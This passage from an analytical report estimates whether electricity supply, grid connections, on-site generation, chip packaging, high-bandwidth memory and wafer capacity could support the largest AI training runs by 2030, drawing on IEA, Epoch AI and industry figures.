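| Ostrovsky (United States only) | 100 GW | 876 TWh | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Faster chip path | 305 GW | 2,670 TWh | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| RAND | 327 GW | 2,865 TWh | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| Doubling every year | 480 GW | 4,205 TWh | 12.5% | 8.8% |

(The shares use the IEA's 33,600 TWh as the world total. That total already includes the IEA's own data-centre forecast, so at the higher rows it would need to be larger and the shares slightly smaller. Doubling every year, for example, would give about 11% instead of 12.5%.)

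By the same measure, the IEA's 465 TWh is 1.4%, between the slower chip path and the 100 GW forecast in the last column. The IEA and RAND therefore disagree mostly about how many chips the industry will make. The assumed load factor matters much less. Raising it from 70% to 100% increases the result by only 43%, while the two chip paths differ almost fivefold.

If the United States keeps its 72% share of the world's AI computing power, the 100 GW figure for American sites would imply about 140 GW worldwide. Ostrovsky also says that data centres' power requirements have been doubling every year, but that rate would lead to far more than 100 GW. American sites would have needed about 22 GW for the chips they had bought by the end of 2025, and four doublings would take that to about 350 GW. Reaching 100 GW in the same four years would take growth of 47% a year.

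Capacity looks very unlikely to double every year through 2029. In 2029 alone, developers would have to add 240 GW, including cooling. The servers would account for about 200 GW of that, ten times the yearly shipments in the IEA's Base Case for 2030.

The faster chip path is easier to defend because sales followed it almost exactly up to mid-2026. It would add about 20 GW of servers in 2026 and 35 GW in 2027. The IEA cites analysts' estimates that high-bandwidth memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI-ready servers a year through 2027. If those estimates are right, sales can stay on the faster path in 2026 but not in 2027, unless chips become more efficient or memory makers expand sooner than expected. The most reasonable expectation is growth between the two chip paths, which would exceed the IEA's central forecast.

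### Whether the world could generate enough

World electricity consumption is set to grow by about 5,400 TWh between 2025 and 2030, or almost 1,100 TWh a year. The faster chip path, at a 70% load factor, would need about 1,870 TWh in 2030, roughly 1,400 TWh more than the IEA expects AI-focused sites to use. That would raise the world's yearly growth by about a quarter. The world can add generation quickly. The IEA forecasts that solar panels will generate around 600 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase larger than the total consumption of all data centres in 2025. However, solar output varies through the day and can't supply a training run around the clock without storage or another source.

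In the United States, the same growth would be much harder to supply. The IEA expects US consumption to rise by slightly more than 420 TWh in five years, to roughly 4,600 TWh in 2030, with data centres accounting for about half of the increase. Its 2025 forecast had American data centres of all kinds using about 425 TWh by then, about 9% of the total. Ostrovsky's 100 GW, for AI alone, would use 613 TWh at a 70% load factor. On the faster chip path, with 72% of the capacity in the United States, American AI sites would use about 1,350 TWh, nearly 30% of the national consumption the IEA expects.

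US generation has hardly grown for decades, so this would be an abrupt change. But Ostrovsky points out that demand has hardly grown either, and that electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs. A developer that can afford the chips can usually outbid other customers for power. China has more experience of rapid growth, and the IEA expects Chinese electricity consumption to rise by 520 TWh a year, more than it expects the United States to add in five years. China has only about 10% of the world's AI chips, so most of that growth will serve other uses.

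### Forecasts based on requests for power

Utilities and grid operators can use developers' connection requests to anticipate where new demand will appear, but these requests can greatly exaggerate future consumption. The IEA gives the example of Texas, where the main grid operator publishes unusually clear data. Requests from large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW in April 2025 and over 230 GW in January 2026. The highest demand the grid has ever met is 85 GW.

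If all 230 GW ran at full power, it would use about 2,000 TWh a year, more than four times what the world's data centres used in 2025. If AI server shipments are anywhere near the IEA's 20 GW a year, there won't be enough servers to fill that capacity by 2030. The IEA says developers won't complete all of these projects. Asking for power is much cheaper than building a data centre, and a developer can ask in several places before choosing one. Many grid operators now require larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which should remove some of the speculative requests.

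Completed projects may also use less power than their operators requested. Operators fill data centres with servers gradually, and the IEA notes that they often request a larger connection than they need at first. A forecast that adds up requested capacity and assumes full use would therefore be too high.

Overestimates of demand can affect electricity prices before anyone builds anything. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Ostrovsky reports that some industry observers instead blame flawed forecasts by the regional grid operator. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices. The comparison is suggestive, but the two markets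 differ in other ways.

Speculative projects are a problem elsewhere too. Developers in China have recently cancelled many data centres. In the Middle East, the planned gigawatt-scale sites have about ten times the capacity of all the region's existing data centres, so whether a regional forecast is right could depend on whether one or two of them are built.

This criticism applies to forecasts based on planned projects, but much less to those of the IEA and RAND, which depend on the supply of servers and chips. It also has little bearing on the largest AI sites, many of which are visibly under construction. The IEA has identified 93 large AI factories with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). At a 70% load factor, they would use about 307 TWh a year, two-thirds of the IEA's April 2026 forecast for all AI-focused sites in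 2030. If developers complete most of them on time, the forecast will probably be too low.

### The energy of a single run

Even a very large training run uses little energy on this scale. Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.001% of the world's electricity in 2025. EPRI and Epoch AI project that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, an extrapolation from past runs. Over 200 days at full power, such a run would use:

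**4 GW × 4,800 hours ≈ 19 TWh**

**16 GW × 4,800 hours ≈ 77 TWh**

The two runs would use 0.06% and 0.23% of the 33,600 TWh of electricity that the IEA expects the world to use in 2030. The larger run would use less than 1.1 times the increase in the world's annual data centre electricity use between 2024 and 2025.

The power a training run draws is a more serious obstacle than the total energy it uses. A 16 GW run in the United States would take about 3% of the country's average electricity use while it lasted. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, so the developer would need as much power as several large plants generate, supplied to a few sites by the grid or by on-site generators.

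A developer also needs electricity for work other than the training run. If the IEA's projection of 465 TWh for AI worldwide in 2030 is right, a developer with 11% of that electricity, matching OpenAI's recent share of computing power, would have about 51 TWh for the year. The benchmark run would draw an average of 3 to 6 GW over 200 days, using 14 to 29 TWh, or 28% to 56% of the developer's electricity for the year. Final training runs have typically used about an eighth of a developer's computing or less.

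The developer could do it by cutting back on experiments and service to its users, or by obtaining a larger share of the world's chips. On the faster chip path, an 11% share would be about 205 TWh, and the run would need only 7% to 14% of that. The IEA's forecast therefore includes enough electricity for the benchmark run, but only if a developer gives the run far more of its resources than developers have usually given to one model.

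## Power-supply records: whether electricity can be delivered where the chips are

The benchmark run would take less than 0.1% of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use in 2030, but power has to reach the chips through particular lines and transformers with limited capacity. A gigawatt site needs a grid connection large enough for its peak draw, transformers to lower the voltage, and firm generation, meaning power plants that can run whenever the site needs them. All of this has to be in one place by the date the chips arrive. If any part is late, the site has to wait, as Meta's finished buildings at Hyperion may have to wait for gas plants.

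### From application to first power

A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection, stating how much power it wants and by when. The operator then studies whether the grid can supply the new load securely and which lines, substations and transformers it would have to add. New power plants and batteries need connection studies too, so a rush of applications from one group delays the others. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects of all these kinds are waiting to connect, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. After the study, the operator orders the equipment and builds the upgrades while the developer builds the data centre.

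The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) gives waiting times for transformers, turbines and grid connections. The times for data centres and power lines are rougher because they come from O'Sullivan's *Data centers and AI* (2026), a news summary of the agency's November outlook.

| Step | Wait | Ready, if started in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |
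| Transformers | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |
| High-voltage line or new substation | 4–6 years | 2030–2032 |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years | 2031 |
| Whole grid connection, in slow regions | 5–10 years | 2031–2036 |

The steps overlap, so a site's total wait is as long as the slowest one. These waits have grown quickly. O'Sullivan reports that transformers, for example, used to arrive within 6 to 12 months, but that the highest-rated models, which a gigawatt site is likely to need, can now take up to five years.

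The IEA writes that grid connections can take five to ten years in many jurisdictions and that turbine deliveries could take around five. These are the two longest waits in the table, and neither is an average. Some of the largest AI sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so a developer that chooses its location well or brings its own generators can get power much sooner. But a developer that joins an ordinary queue in a slow region today will probably get its power too late for a run in 2030. Most of the electricity for that year's largest runs will have to come from connections that developers have already applied for and turbines they have already ordered.

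A finished connection is also of little use if the region's power plants can't meet peak demand. PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers parts of the country from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, including northern Virginia. It pays power plant owners in advance to be available when demand is highest. In 2025 it couldn't buy enough future capacity to meet the demand it projected, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. MISO, whose grid runs from Minnesota to Louisiana, warned in a study of growing risks there too unless developers add more plants.

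### Where plans exceed the grid

In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA named Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where planned data centres far exceed what the grid can now support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* puts the combined needs of 140 proposed British data centres at up to 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

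Developers make the local problem worse by building close together. Most new data centres are near cities of more than a million people and near other data centres, and half of those planned will need at least 200 MW, according to BusinessGhana's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies*. The grid in one county can therefore run out of capacity while lines a few hundred kilometres away have some to spare.

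In Texas, requests for power from large users had passed 230 GW by January 2026. The queue of new power plants included 225 GW of wind and solar projects but only 57 GW of gas plants, though the gas figure had doubled in nine months. If developers built every gas plant in the queue, those plants could supply about a quarter of the requested load. Batteries, the largest single technology in the queue, could store some solar power for the evening but would not generate any.

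These queues are good evidence that local grids can't serve every applicant by the date it wants, but they include so many speculative projects that they are poor evidence of a national limit. One planned site in Amarillo, Texas, is supposed to need 17 GW, more than twice the capacity of the largest American power plant. In April 2026, Energy Central called it hypothetical and said it had no tenant. Applicants that do intend to build can also move to another region if the wait is too long.

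Counts of cancelled projects have a similar weakness. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures the IEA took from Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes. The IEA puts the full cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre, chips included, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At that price, $98 billion would buy 2 to 2.5 GW, about as much as the AI servers that manufacturers shipped in an average quarter of 2025. That would be a large loss for three months, but the total includes delayed projects that may still open. Chip sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, which suggests that developers were finding room elsewhere, but it is too early to be sure because a project blocked in 2025 would not have needed most of its chips until about 2027.

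The limit also differs between countries. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured China's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there treated electricity as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). One visitor's impressions prove little, but they fit the rapid growth that the IEA expects in China's electricity use. Chinese developers are mainly short of chips, while American developers face grid delays, so a forecast of AI growth based on either country's limit would be wrong for the other.

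### Gas turbines on site

A developer that can't wait for the grid can generate its own power. The best-known example is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the company set up gas turbines and had a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days, as Ostrovsky recounts. But Colossus opened in September 2024, before the rush for turbines, and the benchmark run would need a connection of roughly 4 to 8 GW, about 30 to 60 times as much.

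Self-generation also takes more equipment than a grid connection of the same size. When a plant on the grid breaks down or stops for maintenance, hundreds of others can make up the supply. A site that generates all its own power needs spare turbines, plus extra ones to follow changes in its load. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 GW for a 1 GW site.

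Developers plan to build 47 GW of on-site gas power at American data centres, according to slides the IEA presented in June 2026. Using satellite images, the agency found that about a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building. Those projects would total about 9 GW if they are of average size. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If that figure refers to turbine capacity, it could support a load of only 9 to 21 GW, because on-site plants are built with more capacity than the load they serve.

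That is enough for one benchmark run, and possibly for two or three, but far too little for the 100 GW that American AI data centres could need by then. The IEA doubts that installing on-site gas is generally faster than connecting to the grid. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and a developer that orders a turbine now faces a wait of about five years.

On-site turbines can also pollute the air nearby. In a 2025 analysis for the magazine TIME, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in neighbourhoods near Colossus after the turbines were installed. According to Ostrovsky, the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. xAI could have avoided some of this pollution with better equipment or a more remote site, but either would probably have added to the 122 days. The speed of the Memphis project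 is therefore not a reliable guide to how fast other developers could build where residents and regulators are watching from the start.

### Solar, batteries and nuclear contracts

Solar panels are quick to install, but a training run needs power all night. A 1 GW load uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. If panels averaged a quarter of their rated output, the site would need 4 GW of them. If they covered the load directly for eight hours, batteries would have to supply the other 16 GWh. Most battery systems discharge within a few hours, so the site would need several times the storage of a typical installation with the same power rating. Even that much storage wouldn't cover a week of cloud.

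Letting chips sit idle some of the time is an unattractive alternative. In a discussion of the forum post *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck*, one participant estimated that an H100 uses about $1,800 of electricity a year at Texas industrial prices, and that leaving it idle 10% of the time wastes about $800 of its value. A power source that was unavailable that often would have to cut the electricity bill by more than 40% to break even. The participant expected developers to prefer gas for this reason, and most on-site projects do use it. Solar panels can still save fuel at sites that have turbines to run at night.

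Nuclear plants run around the clock, which suits training. Technology companies have signed agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, a new type that manufacturers plan to build largely in factories. According to the IEA, these agreements covered about 25 GW at the end of 2024 and 45 GW a year later. But the agency doesn't expect the first of these reactors to operate until around 2030, so they will contribute almost nothing to training runs before then.

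A contract with an existing nuclear plant can start sooner, but it usually changes who pays for the electricity without increasing how much the region can generate. Unless the data centre is next to the plant, the power travels over the same lines as everyone else's. The same is true of contracts for wind and solar power. Data-centre companies have signed enough of these to match almost half of the industry's current electricity consumption, but this has not shortened the queue for grid connections.

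### Flexible demand

Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as late afternoon in a heatwave. At most other times, many plants and lines have spare capacity. A data centre that agreed to use less during the peak hours could therefore connect without raising the peak.

Researchers at Duke University estimated how much new load American grids could accept on those terms. In the result that Ostrovsky reports, data centres that cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, would free 76 GW. That is about three-quarters of the 100 GW forecast for American AI data centres. The sacrifice is small:

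**0.25% × 8,760 hours ≈ 22 hours a year at zero power, or 44 hours at half power**

The 76 GW is a national total, so it doesn't show whether a particular site could connect. A data centre that stops for 22 hours a year still needs full power for the other 8,738, and the local line and transformers have to carry it. Flexible demand mostly reduces the need for new power plants, and it helps less at a site held up by a missing substation.

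Little computation would be lost. If all 22 hours fell within a 200-day training run, the run would take less than 0.5% longer. The practical difficulty is that chips work in step during pretraining because they exchange results after every batch, so an operator can't switch off a quarter of them and expect the rest to continue as before. It has to either slow every chip down or save the run, stop it and restart it later. Developers already save runs regularly in case hardware fails, so a planned pause is possible. But a site that also serves users would have to send their requests elsewhere, perhaps at the busiest time of day.

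Running chips in step causes another problem for the grid. Chips draw much more power while calculating than while waiting for data, and thousands of them switch between the two at the same moment. The IEA reports that the server load at AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. At a 1 GW site running a single job, demand could rise or fall by 500 MW almost at once, which is comparable to the output of a sizeable power station. A grid operator may hesitate to rely on such a site to reduce its load smoothly on request.

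Batteries help with both problems, since they can absorb the swings and carry part of the load through a peak of a few hours while the chips keep working. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. It also recommends that grid operators offer "non-firm" connections, which let a site connect sooner if it accepts that the operator may cut its power when supply is tight. Of the alternatives, this seems the most promising for training, because a run can pause for an afternoon more easily than a hospital or a chatbot can. But Ostrovsky describes only early proposals, and grid operators have little experience of gigawatt customers keeping such agreements.

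### Can money shorten the wait?

Some analysts think electricity will become available wherever the chips are installed, because it costs much less than they do. The forum estimate assumes that an H100 costs $40,000 and loses 20% of that, or $8,000, each year. The chip also uses $1,800 of electricity a year. If the price of electricity doubled, the yearly cost of owning and running the chip would rise by only 18%. An owner with chips ready to run could pay about four times the normal price for power and still do better than leaving them switched off, provided the computation was worth at least as much as the value the chips were losing.

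Building a power plant for a data centre would add relatively little to its cost. A cutting-edge 1 GW AI data centre would cost $40–50 billion. On the IEA's figures, a nuclear plant of the same capacity would add 10% to 20% to that, even though nuclear is an expensive way to generate electricity. Expanding the grid is also affordable on this scale. IIR reports that the world needs to raise its yearly grid investment by about 50% by 2030, from roughly $400 billion. The extra $200 billion a year would serve all electricity users, and it is about a quarter of what the IEA expects companies to invest in data centres in an average year to 2030.

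This is why Ostrovsky thinks American supply will "probably" keep up with demand. Epoch AI's researchers have sometimes disagreed about power. Pilz and colleagues expected it to be the main constraint on the largest systems by 2030, but eight months later four others at Epoch AI argued in a newsletter, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think".

The economic argument explains why developers will pay, but not how fast suppliers can deliver. A factory that has sold its turbines for the next five years can't supply a new buyer next month at any price. It can expand, but that takes time, and the manufacturer has to believe that demand will last long enough to pay for the new factory. Transformer makers also depend on materials and parts from a few suppliers, many in China. Permits and local consent are even harder to secure with money. The National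 Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* concludes that the United States has the technical ability to build the gas wells, pipelines and plants that AI would need, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. A developer can offer a town jobs and tax revenue, but residents who object to turbines or higher electricity bills may still refuse, as the 20 blocked or delayed projects suggest.

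Both sides are partly right, because one is mostly talking about total supply and the other about a single buyer's share. Higher bids can't do much before 2030 to increase the total number of turbines and transformers, but they can change who gets them. If an AI company outbids a utility for a turbine, the company gets its power sooner and the utility's customers wait. So a shortage that slowed the whole industry could still leave one very rich developer with enough power for one very large run.

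In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that the seven American sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, would together exceed 9 GW by 2029. At the time, one site was operating, with 0.3 GW, and the other six were under construction. If half the planned capacity arrived too late, the remaining 4.5 GW would still be just enough for the benchmark run at the low end of its 4 to 8 GW range. OpenAI would then have to link the sites and give nearly all their power to one model for months. If the delays were worse, it would need more efficient chips than the estimate assumes or have to finish the run after 2030.

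## Factory capacity: packaging, memory and wafers

A developer with 4 to 8 GW of power still needs millions of new accelerators, whose supply depends on four companies' factories. The IEA's November 2026 outlook lists chip packaging and memory among the shortages holding back data centres.

### How factories make an accelerator

An accelerator begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. TSMC, a Taiwanese company with about 90% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity, builds circuits on the wafer and cuts it into dies, the processors that do the arithmetic. Its newest processes have names such as 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, with smaller numbers meaning denser circuits. Epoch AI assumes that 50% to 85% of the dies on an advanced wafer work, with larger dies failing more often.

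SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each unit is a stack of 8 or 12 layers of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers.

Advanced packaging joins the dies to the memory. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains, TSMC's version, CoWoS, puts them side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with much denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows. TSMC makes interposers on wafers too, so analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers a month. If packaging fails, the dies and memory already attached go to waste.

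Packaging is the quickest of the three to expand. According to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), the machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive. Leading-edge wafer capacity takes much longer to add. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume. Adding a factory for an existing process is faster, but still takes years.

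Memory makers also need new factories, but these add less output than they used to. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of SK Hynix's October results call, reports the company's warning that more factories don't necessarily mean more supply. HBM takes more manufacturing resources than ordinary memory, and finer circuits no longer raise output as much as they did. SK Hynix is also wary of building too much. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company will build factory shells early but open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires.

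### Packaging has grown faster than planned

In 2024, packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the main limits on chip production. TSMC's packaging capacity was about 15,000 wafers a month in late 2023, and the company planned to reach 33,000 to 35,000 by late 2024. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year through 2030.

In 2024, TSMC planned to expand its CoWoS capacity by 60% a year through 2026 (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*). Starting from 15,000 wafers a month, that growth would have given about 61,000 by the end of 2026, a level TSMC passed a year early.

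| End of year | TSMC packaging capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (expected) | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 (reported plan) | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 (reported plan) | 260,000 |

TSMC doesn't publish these capacities, so every row is an outside estimate. The first three come from analysts' figures that Epoch AI collected, and the fourth from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which cites investors. Chen calls the 2027 figure market chatter, though it fits TSMC's reported plan to expand by more than 60% by 2027. The 2028 figure is the weakest because it rests on AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a Taiwanese news report.

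Chip designers used the new capacity as it arrived. Nvidia, Google and AMD together used about 287,000 packaging wafers in 2024 and 513,000 in 2025, a rise of 79%. That is near the top of the range Epoch AI had expected, although the number of chips probably rose less because newer chips take up more of each wafer.

Other companies can add to TSMC's packaging capacity. TrendForce estimates that outside packaging firms will add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Intel has a competing packaging technology, and Wei said he would welcome its success because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy TSMC's wafers.

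### What happened to memory in 2026

The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron. Micron's quarterly HBM sales rose from just over $1 billion to nearly $2 billion within half a year. Nvidia's HBM purchases almost tripled, partly because its B300 chip has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the H100. Epoch AI found that HBM's share of the leading chip designers' spending on components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

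The shortage then spread well beyond HBM. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year earlier and its operating margin was 80%. Most of that increase must have come from higher prices, because the published growth rates imply that costs rose by only about 63%. If each unit of memory cost as much to make as before, SK Hynix sold at most 63% more memory, at about 2.6 times the price.

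This average covers all the company's products, including storage chips, so it isn't a price for HBM. SK Hynix has already settled next year's HBM volumes and prices with customers, which suggests HBM prices move more slowly than others. High prices for ordinary memory could make the HBM shortage worse by giving manufacturers less reason to switch production lines to HBM.

SK Hynix now predicts a general memory shortage through 2030. A year ago, in Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025), it predicted tight HBM supply through 2027. The company also describes its DRAM and HBM output as effectively sold out through 2029. Long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, but the rest of the sold-out claim depends on deals still under negotiation.

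More memory supply is coming. SK Hynix's newest factory, M15X in Cheongju, should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and the first factory at its much larger Yongin site is due to start up in 2027. Samsung is also selling more HBM. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung probably overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 권 and 박.

### Which input binds now

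The tightest input shifted from packaging to memory during 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98–99% of TSMC's packaging capacity around the start of the year but only 84% by the end, while their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose to 97%.

Packaging, memory and wafers were all in short supply in 2026. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported tight supply for both packaging and TSMC's two most advanced processes. According to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), Wei said in October that the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow.

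Memory is probably the tightest of the three. SK Hynix says customers want more than twice as much as it can supply, while TrendForce put the packaging shortfall at about 20% in June and expected it to fall to 10% by the end of the year. But customers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, and sellers have reason to advertise strong demand. SK Hynix asks for deposits, which should remove some of the inflated orders. Wei is somewhat sceptical of forecasts from TSMC's customers. He said he believes each one is honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth", and TSMC checks the progress of data centres itself before it builds.

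Prices also suggest that memory is scarcer than packaging, though less clearly than they seem to. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible rise in packaging prices that is far smaller than the rise SK Hynix's results imply for memory. But TSMC deliberately avoids sudden large increases, so its prices understate how scarce packaging is.

The best evidence is that some customers now want HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12. SK Hynix says they are spreading a limited amount of memory over more stacks so that they can build more accelerators. This makes sense only if they expect to have enough processors and packaging for the extra accelerators. Each stack may lose little capacity, because the next generation of HBM holds more per layer. For example, eight layers of 4 gigabytes hold 32 gigabytes, compared with 36 for twelve layers of 3 gigabytes.

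### From wafers to computing

Packaging capacity converts into computing power as follows:

**computing = packaging wafers × working chips per wafer × speed per chip**

A B300 has two processor dies of roughly 800 mm² each and eight memory stacks of 121 mm². With small gaps between them, these need an interposer of about 2,800 mm², or 53 mm square. A wafer has 25 times that area, but only about 17 such squares fit inside the circle. If 95% of the packages work, the wafer gives 16 chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100:

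**10,000 wafers × 16 × 2.5 = 400,000 H100-equivalents**

In 2025, the four big designers used about 560,000 packaging wafers and sold about 12.5 million H100-equivalents, an average of 22 per wafer instead of 40. Many of those wafers went to older or slower chips, and some chips went unsold. Nvidia ended the year with about 700,000 H200s in stock, and US export rules had left it with another 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a slower model for China.

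For growth rates, only the yearly changes matter. If factories package 60% more wafers each year and each wafer gives 1.6 times as much computing, output grows by:

**1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.56 times a year**

This is almost exactly the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI has measured in chip sales since 2024. To see whether TSMC's plans could sustain it, take the average capacity during each year, assuming steady growth between the year-end figures:

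| Year | Average packaging wafers a month | Growth in wafers | Growth in computing at 1.6× per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,000 | | |
| 2026 | 100,000 | 1.86× | 3.0× |
| 2027 | 165,000 | 1.65× | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 230,000 | 1.39× | 2.2× |

If designers sell 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, packaging capacity would allow sales of about 79 million in 2027 and 177 million in 2028. The world's stock would then reach about 306 million at the end of 2028, close to the 313 million it would reach by growing 2.5-fold a year. Packaging at other firms would allow more sales. In 2029, though, another 2.5-fold rise in sales would need a much larger expansion of packaging capacity than the one reported for 2028.

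The assumption of 1.6 times per wafer is a little high. A chip can become faster just by getting larger, but fewer chips with larger packages fit on each wafer. The B300 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 but has two processor dies to the H100's one, so each die is only 25% faster. Rubin also has two main dies and is almost 9 times as fast as an H100, or about 4.5 times per die. Speed per die therefore grew 1.46-fold a year over the four years between the H100 and Rubin. At this rate, computing would grow 2.4-fold in 2027 and 2.0-fold in 2028.

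*台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC already produces packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. Even if such packages make each accelerator much faster, they will increase computing power per wafer by much less.

Memory could keep sales below what packaging allows. The IEA cites an HBM limit of 25 GW of new AI servers a year. Based on Epoch AI's projections of computing per megawatt, that would be about 28 million H100-equivalents if the servers were all B300s, or 64 million if they were all Rubins. An even split by power gives 46 million, well below the 79 million that packaging would allow in 2027. The stock at the end of that year would then be about 96 million instead of 125 million, a delay of several months.

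The 25 GW estimate could be too low for Rubin, however. Rubin has about as much memory as a B300 but draws roughly 1.6 times as much power, so the HBM for 25 GW of B300s would be enough for about 40 GW of Rubins. How much the memory shortage limits computing in 2027 therefore depends heavily on how quickly Nvidia can switch to Rubin.

### AI's share of leading-edge wafers

AI chip designers already take nearly all the HBM and most of the advanced packaging, so further growth in their use of either has to come from new capacity. But they can get more wafers from existing capacity, because most wafers still go into phones, PCs and other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 7.1% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2024 and about 10% in 2025. Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the 2025 share at about 12%, and its May 2026 introduction to the dataset gives about 11% for both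 years.

On the first set of figures, AI's use rose 2.2-fold, from about 177,000 wafers to 383,000. Total output grew 53%, from 2.5 million to 3.8 million wafers, and AI's share of it rose by about 40%, from roughly 7% to 10%. Other products also received nearly 50% more wafers than in 2024, so AI had not yet taken wafers from them overall. These totals could be somewhat high, because Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by fixed wafer prices and would count a price rise as extra wafers.

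The data series ends in 2025. If AI's use of wafers grew in line with packaging in 2026, and total output grew by 25% to 50%, AI's share would now be between 12% and 15%. Competition is greater than this average suggests for 3 nm wafers, which Rubin and several of its rivals need. If all of AI's 2025 wafers had been 3 nm, they would have taken 27% of that year's 3 nm supply.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nm. 张 gives the dates for four new factories:

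| New 3 nm factory | Production due |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Second in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to expand capacity for 2 nm and the next process by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. As phone makers move to 2 nm, they may leave more 3 nm capacity for AI.

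AI companies can also outbid other buyers for wafers, because a wafer of accelerators sells for far more than a wafer of phone chips. If AI's share of wafers rose from 10% to 80%, its supply would grow eightfold with no new factories. Taking the remaining 20% would add only another 25%, and after that AI's supply could grow only as fast as TSMC and its competitors built factories.

Wafer supply is unlikely to limit AI training before 2030. If AI's use of wafers grows 60% a year from 2025, it will reach about 2.5 million wafers in 2029. That is 66% of the world's 2025 output, or 27% of 2029 output if the total grows 25% a year. Competition for wafers could still raise prices and delay some chips, and phone and PC manufacturers would have to accept slower growth or older processes.

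### China's separate supply

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, so these estimates provide little information about it. US export controls prevent Huawei from buying advanced dies from TSMC or HBM from the three main makers, and they keep the most advanced lithography machines out of Chinese factories.

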